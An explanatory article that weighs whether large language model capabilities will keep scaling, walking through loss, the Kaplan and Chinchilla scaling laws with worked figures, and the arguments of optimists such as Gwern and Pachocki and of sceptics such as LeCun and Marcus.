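# Will AI Capabilities Keep Scaling Rapidly? The Dispute over Large Language Models

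## What is being scaled, and what the two sides dispute

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They have improved quickly since about 2020, and for much of that time developers improved them by using bigger computers, more text and larger models. Whether this can continue is one of the main disputes in artificial intelligence. One side expects rapid gains to continue. The other holds that larger language models will never produce human-like intelligence, or that progress will be uneven and depend on new ideas. Much of the dispute arises because the two sides use the word "scaling" to mean different things.

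### How developers build and run a language model

An LLM is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, which is an adjustable number called a parameter. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets their values. It shows the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next example. Deep learning means training networks with many layers in this way.

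In pretraining, the first stage, the examples are mostly text and the task is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. After "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language, facts and code, but it only continues text. In *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It* (2026), the podcaster Adam Gordon Bell recalls that he couldn't get GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write a tweet about an article just by asking. He had to type in an article and a sample tweet, then another pair, then the new article, so that a tweet was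 the likely continuation.

Post-training teaches the base model to follow instructions. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and a reward makes successful behaviour more likely. The reward can come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up SSI, described the basic procedure in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The model takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution, something grades the solution, and the grade becomes the training signal for every step. On a long task the model learns nothing until the end, which is one reason this kind of training uses so much computing power.

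The finished model also uses computing power, called inference compute, each time it answers. Since 2024 developers have found that using more of it helps. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answers at once offers a sugar cube, while a reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and settles on the coffee bean. Developers also connect a model to ordinary software, called a harness, that lets it search the web, run programs or keep notes. The model and harness together make an agent.

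### Loss, the number that pretraining lowers

Pretraining has a single measure of success, the model's loss on text it has not seen. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is 0.22 if that probability was 0.8, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. The loss on the whole text is the average over its tokens, and lower is better. Researchers often quote the loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate the loss to a model's parameters, data and training compute.

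Loss can seem to have little to do with anything a user would care about. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of how well successive base models predict OpenAI's own code, in a post for OpenAI titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. Nobody would guess from those percentages how much the models differ in what they can do, and Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

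Loss is an incomplete measure of ability, since writing out a chain of thought raises a model's ability drastically without lowering its loss at all, as Pachocki points out. Losses from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company splits text into tokens differently and tests on its own data. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model, which scored 0.819, with OpenAI's only because it used OpenAI's test data and the same tokens.

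### Three meanings of "scaling"

In the narrowest sense, scaling means using more parameters, text and compute in pretraining, the first stage of training. This is what most people meant by the word between 2020 and 2023. Sutskever told Patel that the word itself had shaped the industry because it made clear what to do. He said companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment, since more data and compute would reliably give a better model, while research might give nothing.

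In a broader sense, scaling means using more compute at any stage, including reinforcement learning and inference. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used the word this way, writing that every so often "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit," from pretraining up to 2023 to reinforcement learning from 2024. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord quotes the remark in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* and objects that the two kinds of training differ too deeply for one to expect the second to behave like the first. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that a gain which takes 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more compute in reinforcement learning. Sutskever also doubts the term, and said of the move to reinforcement learning,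 "I wouldn't even call it scaling."

People also use "scaling" loosely to mean the rise of capability over time, whatever causes it. They share charts of test scores by release date as proof that "scaling works", but these charts don't show how much compute was used. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress sped up on most of the measures it examined at about the time reasoning models arrived. Over the same few months, developers increased inference compute, relied more on reinforcement learning and had models produce reasoning tokens, so one cannot tell from the curve of scores alone how much each change contributed.

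Mowshowitz notes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models became far more capable through post-training and reasoning. Scaling had therefore stalled in the narrow sense even though it was going very well in the loose one. The flat stretch may be partly an artefact, a concern Ord has raised, since the test data is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period. Pretraining loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

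### How the argument slips between meanings

The most common mistake is to treat a claim about scaling in the narrow sense as a claim about scaling in the loose sense. Sutskever, for example, was reported as saying that returns from larger pretraining had plateaued. The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* says it is a mistake to conclude from this that AI had hit a ceiling, since pretraining is only one of several stages. The plateau also has more than one explanation, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's research chief, suggested that companies had simply found easier gains elsewhere. In a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but on hold until the easy gains from reasoning run out.

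Optimists can make mistakes here too. Someone who expected human-level AI soon *because* larger pretraining runs kept improving models, and who then saw those improvements stop, has lost a reason for that forecast. Reasoning models may still justify it, but that is a new argument and needs its own evidence. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* (2025), a forum post, argues that people who think pretraining is mostly exhausted have revised their forecasts far too little. It also grants that they should not return entirely to their old views, because inference compute and better algorithms proved stronger than expected.

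A 2026 exchange shows both problems. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the field, said in a November interview that no company merely enlarges language models any more, though the companies let the public think they do. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's February remark that cleverness and new methods matter little compared with compute, data and length of training. Marcus is attacking the narrow claim, while Amodei is defending something closer to the broad one, which is not refuted by companies doing more than pretraining. They do disagree about how much credit methods other than training deserve, but the word "scaling" obscures this disagreement.

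Marcus's main evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose harness leaked in March 2026. The harness has more than 500,000 lines of code, 98.4% of which is infrastructure around a simple loop, according to one academic estimate. The leaked files do not include the model, so counting lines cannot show how much the model and the harness each contribute to the agent's performance.

### Four claims that people run together

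Once the meanings are apart, the dispute breaks into at least four claims:

- Capabilities will keep rising fast.
- Pure scaling is enough: larger pretraining alone, with no new methods, will reach human-like intelligence.
- The present line of work, with whatever developers add to it, will end in human-like intelligence.
- Progress will be smooth, so that people can see new abilities coming.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another, and most of the prominent figures do. In a speech reported in the Hindustan Times article *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called LLMs a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence but strong in code, mathematics and law. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus says that Claude Code is that advance but denies that scaling produced it.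 Pachocki forecasts fast progress without promising that it will be smooth. He expects further "transformative capabilities" as loss falls, but adds that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

So evidence against one claim often doesn't refute the others. If pure scaling fails, capabilities may still rise fast by other means. If AI keeps solving hard math problems, that counts against anyone who predicted a general stall, but much less against LeCun, who had already made an exception for mathematics.

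The two sides also define human-like intelligence differently, so a system could meet the description given by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not LeCun's. In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that handles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, and admits that the term is weakly defined. LeCun dislikes the term because he considers human intelligence itself highly specialised. He asks for an intuitive grasp of the physical world, and says that no robot can yet do what a cat can.

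### What "non-linear" can mean

Both sides also say that progress is non-linear, and they can mean nearly opposite things.

Capabilities can jump suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, with no gradual improvement beforehand. Researchers call such abilities emergent and disagree about how unpredictable they are. Part of the effect is arithmetic. If a task has 20 steps and every one must be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such tasks. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. A modest improvement at each step can therefore make a previously useless model useful to someone who needs the whole task done.

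It can also mean a plateau. In one of the report's scenarios for 2030, which the OECD developed, progress stalls as it did with the speed of passenger aircraft. Aircraft speeds climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots.

Or it can mean diminishing returns, so that each further gain takes more resources than the last. Altman describes this in his first observation, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If one step up takes ten times the resources, the next takes a hundred times the original amount and the one after that a thousand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of compute at about $500 million for a leading training run and $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

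Diminishing returns per dollar are compatible with steady progress per year. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The logarithm of a quantity growing at that rate rises by the same amount each year, so under Altman's rule ability would also rise by equal steps for as long as spending kept multiplying. Sceptics who point to the rising cost of each step and optimists who point to steady yearly gains are therefore sometimes describing the same curve. They ought to be arguing about whether the inputs can keep multiplying and whether the steps are worth the price.

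On the price, Altman argues that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so investors have no reason to stop. He offers no figures for this. Pachocki claims that as loss nears the unknown minimum set by randomness in the data, further improvements in loss will shrink, but each will bring a larger leap in intelligence. If either is right, a flattening loss curve would not show that progress is ending.

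The table gives the main positions as of late 2026. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports LeCun's rejection of scaling. His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, including after its own actions. The last row gives the view of the writer Ramez Naam, whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) draws on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI.

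| Position | What its holders reject | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| More resources, at whatever stage, will keep bringing large gains | That AI is close to a ceiling | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Jakub Pachocki |
| Scale still helps, but the next big advance needs new research | That 100 times more scale would transform everything | Ilya Sutskever |
| LLMs will stay useful, but human-level intelligence needs world models | That scaling LLMs leads to human-level intelligence | Yann LeCun |
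| Neural networks need explicit rules and programs beside them | That pure scaling is enough | Gary Marcus |
| Gains are impressive, but slower in real work than on benchmarks | That benchmark trends show how fast AI is advancing at real work | Ramez Naam |

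## The case for continued rapid progress

The case for continued rapid progress starts from scaling laws, which let developers predict roughly how much a larger training run will lower a model's loss. The best-known ones come from two papers, published in 2020 and 2022, whose equations both optimists and sceptics use in their arguments.

### What the two papers measured

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all LLMs, and measured their loss on text kept out of training. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training text from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. They found that the shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

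Size mattered far more. Loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as a shortage of the others wasn't holding the model back. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. The exponents were −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of 5%. Doubling the data cuts it by about 6%, and doubling the compute by about 3%. The trends held over a more than millionfold range, with no sign at the upper end that they were about to stop.

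Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to use additional compute. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with ten times the compute has to choose between a larger model and longer training. They recommended using most of it to enlarge the model, with a little over five times the parameters and less than twice the tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens.

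Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that these models were much too large for the text they had. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
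- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each, which gave a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom.
- They fitted a single formula to all the results.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" found, with every method it used, that parameters and training tokens should increase in roughly equal proportion. Chinchilla, the model built to test this, was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

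Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the training text (1.4 trillion tokens). On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

Kaplan's ratio was wrong for several reasons. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to a model as training proceeds, so that it settles. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, before the model had settled. Those losses were too high, which made short training runs look worse than they were. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best ratio shifts as models grow. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also points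 to Kaplan's omission of embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token. It used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models as small as Kaplan's, counted their parameters Kaplan's way, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's. The old exponent was therefore about right for small models, but developers had applied it to models a hundred times larger.

### The Chinchilla formula and a worked example

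The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The A term is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and the B term is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

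For Chinchilla, the A term is 0.083 and the B term is 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes 100 times the compute, the two terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in compute brings it to about 1.75. The formula also explains why Chinchilla beat Gopher, which was trained on far too little text for its size. Gopher's A term is only 0.052, but its B term is 0.251.

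In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected the constants. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a graph in the original paper, then refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original values fitted the data poorly, partly because rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the B term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. Its error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, but the team had done fewer than 500.

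The practical advice still holds, because the corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter. The faulty ones implied about 70, which was inconsistent with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. But the correction changes the estimate of how much improvement is left, as the table shows.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
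|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

With the original constants, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss to 1.81. With the corrected constants, no amount of compute would lower it quite that far, although the estimated minimum has a standard error of 0.03. The two fits use much the same training runs and give similar losses for Chinchilla, but their estimates of how far any later model can improve on it differ by a third or more.

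### Poor returns that developers can count on

Developers value these formulas because they usually get only one attempt at a very large model. They train small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to choose the large model's size and training length. Chinchilla was planned this way, and the prediction behind it was correct.

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord uses the same arithmetic, with Kaplan's exponents, to show how steeply the need for compute rises. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, and Ord notes that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needed grew that fast. He describes the result as "poor but predictable scaling". GPT-3 used about 70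 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Ord says that people in most other fields would expect a perceptible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would take the need for such increases as a sign that the approach was failing.

Ord's estimate that halving the loss takes a million times more compute depends on Kaplan's formula, which has no floor. Under the Chinchilla formula, a developer who starts at a loss of 1.94 cannot halve it with any amount of compute, because half of 1.94 is below the floor. Only the gap above the floor can shrink, and in the worked example it halves with each hundredfold increase in compute. That is a much smaller increase than Ord's, but the gap was small to begin with. Whether either kind of halving is worth the compute depends on how much it improves the model.

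Optimists reply that small drops in loss can bring large changes in ability. Chinchilla and Gopher are a good test because they had the same compute and almost the same design. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss on general text only about 0.06 below Gopher's, or 0.03 with the corrected constants. Yet Chinchilla scored almost eight percentage points higher on MMLU and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Every hundredfold step in the table lowers loss by more than the gap between these two models.

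*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that some problems may be solvable only above a threshold of spending. If a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, the extra spending might be worthwhile no matter how flat the curve looked. The author isn't sure whether such thresholds exist.

Ord similarly allows that financial returns could grow quickly even though loss fell slowly. He thinks the scaling laws impressed Sutskever and Amodei because there was so much room to spend more. A big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the result might be a system that could replace more than half of human labour.

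### The argument as premises

A falling loss does not by itself imply human-level AI. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out what else the enthusiasts need. Their argument has four premises:

- Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, without new conceptual advances.
- It could fall all the way to the floor, where only the true randomness of text is left.
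- A model at the floor would have a large share of all human abilities, since people use those abilities to write.
- Each affordable step makes models noticeably smarter, so this matters in practice and soon.

nost accepted all of these except the last. The scaling papers support the claim that loss keeps falling, at least over the range they covered. The rest of the case comes from elsewhere.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave a historical reason to think that adding compute beats clever design. In his well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation win by a large margin in the end. Researchers keep building in human knowledge because it helps within a single project, but over a slightly longer period computing gets much cheaper and simpler methods overtake theirs.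 For example, Sutton recalls that the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game.

Sutton's lesson covers all general methods, including chess search, which doesn't involve predicting text. It therefore supports scaling in the broad sense much better than it supports pure scaling. A critic who expects another general method to replace language models can fully accept the lesson.

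### Why predicting text might take general ability

The most detailed argument that prediction leads to intelligence is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay the writer Gwern began in 2020 in response to GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on the training data. Gwern contrasts this with a weaker version, which he attributes to DeepMind at the time, in which scale matters but researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one.

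Gwern describes what a model must learn to reduce its error, which he measures in bits per character rather than the loss per token used above. An untrained model needs 8 bits for each character. Learning that "e" is more common than "z", and how often spaces occur, brings this down to about 5. Learning spelling and common words brings it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words go together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. By then the model has learned the easy patterns, and each further gain requires something more like understanding.

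Those later gains look tiny. Gwern compared two versions of a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream, one with "he" and one with "she". A person notices the wrong pronoun at once, but a model that always got such pronouns right would improve its average by less than 0.02 bits per character. Errors such as describing a character as dead ten sentences after calling them alive affect the average even less. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits, more than 0.4 below the models he was discussing, and argued that this remaining gap contained most of what people mean by intelligence.

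He also suggests why a large network would learn a rule instead of memorising answers. A table of answers is the simpler solution for a few examples of addition, but for all the arithmetic on the internet the table would be huge, and a general procedure for adding is a more compact way to predict the answers. Training with a small network or dataset may never reach that point, which would explain why abilities can appear only at scale.

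Gwern did not find this argument convincing as pure theory. He compared it to algorithms that solve AI on paper but would need a computer larger than the universe. Training might have required more text than exists, or a network might never have learned more than surface facts. He was persuaded by GPT-3, which had more than 100 times the parameters of GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. The argument therefore depends on evidence from actual models, so more recent models are a fair test of it.

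Jakub Pachocki makes a similar argument in a November 2026 post for OpenAI. He describes pretraining as building a compressor, which is equivalent to building a predictor. The equivalence is exact in principle, because a file can use short codes for tokens the model rates as likely and longer codes for unlikely ones. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three, so better predictions produce a smaller file. To compress text well, a model has to use whatever regularities produced it, including facts about the world and the reasoning of the people who wrote it.

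Pachocki thinks later techniques such as reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created. In support, he says that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 was good at using a chain of thought productively, which prompted OpenAI to develop reasoning models. If he is right, the gains from reasoning depended on better prediction even though they don't appear in the loss.

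### How the growth compounds

Optimists expect better prediction to lead to general ability within years because several kinds of growth multiply one another, though it could take centuries, if it happens at all.

Ord does the calculation with estimates that Epoch AI had published by early 2025. Training compute was growing about 4 times a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Each year, a developer could therefore get results that would have taken 12 times the previous year's compute with the previous year's methods. Researchers call this combined measure of compute and efficiency effective compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, now puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at 5 times a year since 2020. With algorithmic progress still at 3 times a year, effective compute grows 15 times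 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase, one step in the table above, takes about 20 months, compared with almost three years from compute growth alone.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner turned this calculation into a forecast in his 2024 essay *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that compute was growing by half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3) a year and that better algorithms contributed another half. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for techniques such as chain of thought and tool use that let a model apply abilities it already has. He compared GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and those of GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student's. He expected effective compute to grow roughly another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, producing another jump of the same size.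 He therefore found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher.

His trend rates alone give growth of 10 times a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. To reach 100,000-fold, he needs the higher of his two estimates for the growth of computing clusters. Training compute has grown faster than his trend rate. The school comparison is a weaker part of the argument because it assumes that equal increases in effective compute bring equal steps up a scale of human ages, and nobody has measured such a scale.

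Most of the growth in compute also comes from higher spending, rather than from the falling price of computing that Sutton had in mind. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, while the cost of leading training runs grows 3.5-fold. Together, these increase compute about fivefold a year, with cheaper computing accounting for only about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Spending has to stop multiplying eventually, though the price of computing can keep falling for a long time.

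The estimate for algorithmic progress is less certain than the one for compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about threefold to fourfold a year, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, that range implies that effective compute grows between 10-fold and 250-fold a year.

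The two factors may not be independent either. The same Epoch AI article describes an experiment that compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. To reach the same loss, a transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 training operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements work like this, some of the measured algorithmic progress depends on using more compute. Progress would then slow by more than the compute figures suggest if spending levelled off.

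That experiment also counts against Ord's argument that better algorithms only reduce the compute needed for each step by a constant factor, without changing the steepness of the curve. The change from LSTMs to transformers made the curve steeper, so the transformers' advantage grew with scale. Ord does think that a future learning method with much better returns could bring a sudden jump once developers ran it on today's data centres.

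Pachocki argues that AI could also speed up progress by contributing to research. He saw a model suddenly begin to solve open mathematics problems, and thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He admits that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but says the field has a history of missing simple ideas for years. He attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation, so there is only a little early evidence for his forecast.

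### Whether the trend will hold

Gary Marcus has long objected that scaling laws are curves researchers have fitted to past training runs, not laws of nature, and that nothing guarantees the next run will fit them.

The people who found the scaling laws mostly agree. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance must flatten out before loss reaches zero, and that some of their constants have no fundamental meaning because they depend on how text is split into tokens. Within two years, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent for the best model size at about 0.5, down from Kaplan's 0.73. They also noticed some curvature in their own results and warned that they might still be overestimating how large models should be.

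Two recent papers measure these errors. *Skaling* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to collections of training runs and tests it on other runs. On one collection, the error far outside the fitted range was about three times the error inside it. Fitting the formula to only an L-shaped selection of the runs made the distant error four times as large, and a revised formula cut that larger error to about a sixth. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests formulas fitted to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. At other ratios, Chinchilla's formula accounted for 78% of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's for only 50%.

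Developers have had to extrapolate a long way. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, more than 800 times as many.

These errors affect how much a developer gains from a larger run and how best to divide the budget, but they have not overturned the basic finding that a larger, well-balanced model has a lower loss. Marcus's objection would defeat the optimists' case only if the trend failed outright or flattened much sooner than the formulas imply, and people have wrongly predicted that several times.

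Gwern was one of them. He had expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 passed that size without any noticeable change. Two years later, he wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that "the curves have not bent." OpenAI's pretraining loss later stayed flat for a long stretch, which looked like a limit to scaling until the loss fell steeply in 2026.

Situational Awareness also discusses MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for high-school students. When it came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and machine learning researchers expected little progress. The best score reached 50% by the middle of 2022 and was above 90% by 2024. Aschenbrenner concludes that one should never bet against deep learning. But the MATH paper had made a narrower claim, that relying only on larger budgets and parameter counts would be impractical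 and that the field would probably need new algorithms. The pessimists were wrong about the timing, but the fast progress refutes the claim about scale only if scale alone produced it, and Aschenbrenner himself gives a lot of the credit to better algorithms and unhobbling.

This record is a good reason to distrust the next confident forecast of a wall. It is weaker evidence that there is no wall, because even a trend that eventually ends will first outlast many predictions of its end. The Chinchilla formula also has a limit, since loss cannot go below the floor. Estimates of that floor from nearly the same data differ by 0.13, as much as the first hundredfold increase in the table would lower the loss.

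### From lower loss to useful ability

nost's doubts were about the step from loss to ability. In 2021 nost thought that larger models mainly made existing skills more reliable and added no fundamentally new ones. The evidence was a comparison in the GPT-3 paper. On most language tasks, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 had abilities that prompting failed to bring out, nost argued, or the extra size had added very little.

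nost also pointed out a problem with the tests. A larger model is better at guessing what the writer of a prompt wants, and this is easy to mistake for being better at the task itself. Scores that rise with size can therefore exaggerate the gain in ability. By the time the post appeared, nost no longer endorsed everything in it and had found work showing that researchers could get much more out of GPT-style models with better methods.

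The post predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That has turned out wrong. OpenAI's models now solve mathematics problems that had defeated professionals, which GPT-3 could not do. How much lower loss contributed is less clear, because OpenAI was also improving its reasoning training over the same years. The breakthroughs began with a base model of lower loss, which is some evidence that lower loss helped. A better test would apply identical post-training to base models with different losses and compare the results, but Pachocki's post includes no such experiment.

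Pachocki's claim that leaps in intelligence will grow as loss nears the floor is also hard to test, because intelligence has no agreed unit for comparing leaps. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, compares loss with human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. It applies the same objection to benchmark scales. Someone whose chance of beating an opponent on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88% has not necessarily gained two equal units of mathematical ability. The particular things that a new model can do and an old one could not are better evidence for the optimists.

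Gwern's idea that the last bits are the deepest can also count against the case for scaling. nost imagined a case in which the abilities that matter most lie in the last sliver of loss above the floor, where no affordable amount of scaling would reach them. With the formula's original constants, closing nine-tenths of the gap between Chinchilla and the floor would take about five million times Chinchilla's compute, and over 3,000 trillion tokens of text if methods did not improve. That increase in compute would take less than six years if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and nearly ten if only raw compute grows.

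Much therefore depends on where in the gap the valuable abilities lie, which the formula doesn't specify. Pachocki has at least given a range in which to look for the next ones, a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own code. Outsiders will be able to check this if the company keeps publishing its figures.

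## The case that language models cannot reach human-like intelligence

Yann LeCun rejects the optimists' assumption that a model which predicts text well enough will have most human abilities. He thinks that text leaves out most of what people know about the world, and that a system that produces one token after another cannot plan. Gary Marcus thinks neural networks imitate patterns without learning the rules behind them. François Chollet thinks most tests reward practice rather than intelligence.

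### Whether errors compound

LeCun's best-known argument takes one line of algebra. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each token an LLM writes has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. For 1,000 tokens, P is about 0.00004 if e is 1%, and 0.37 if e is 0.1%. LeCun concluded that LLMs are "doomed" and that nobody can fix this without a major redesign. He used the same word at a New York University seminar in September 2025, as reported in PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

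The algebra is right, but it depends on assumptions that *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) spells out: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent of one another, and no error can ever be repaired. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

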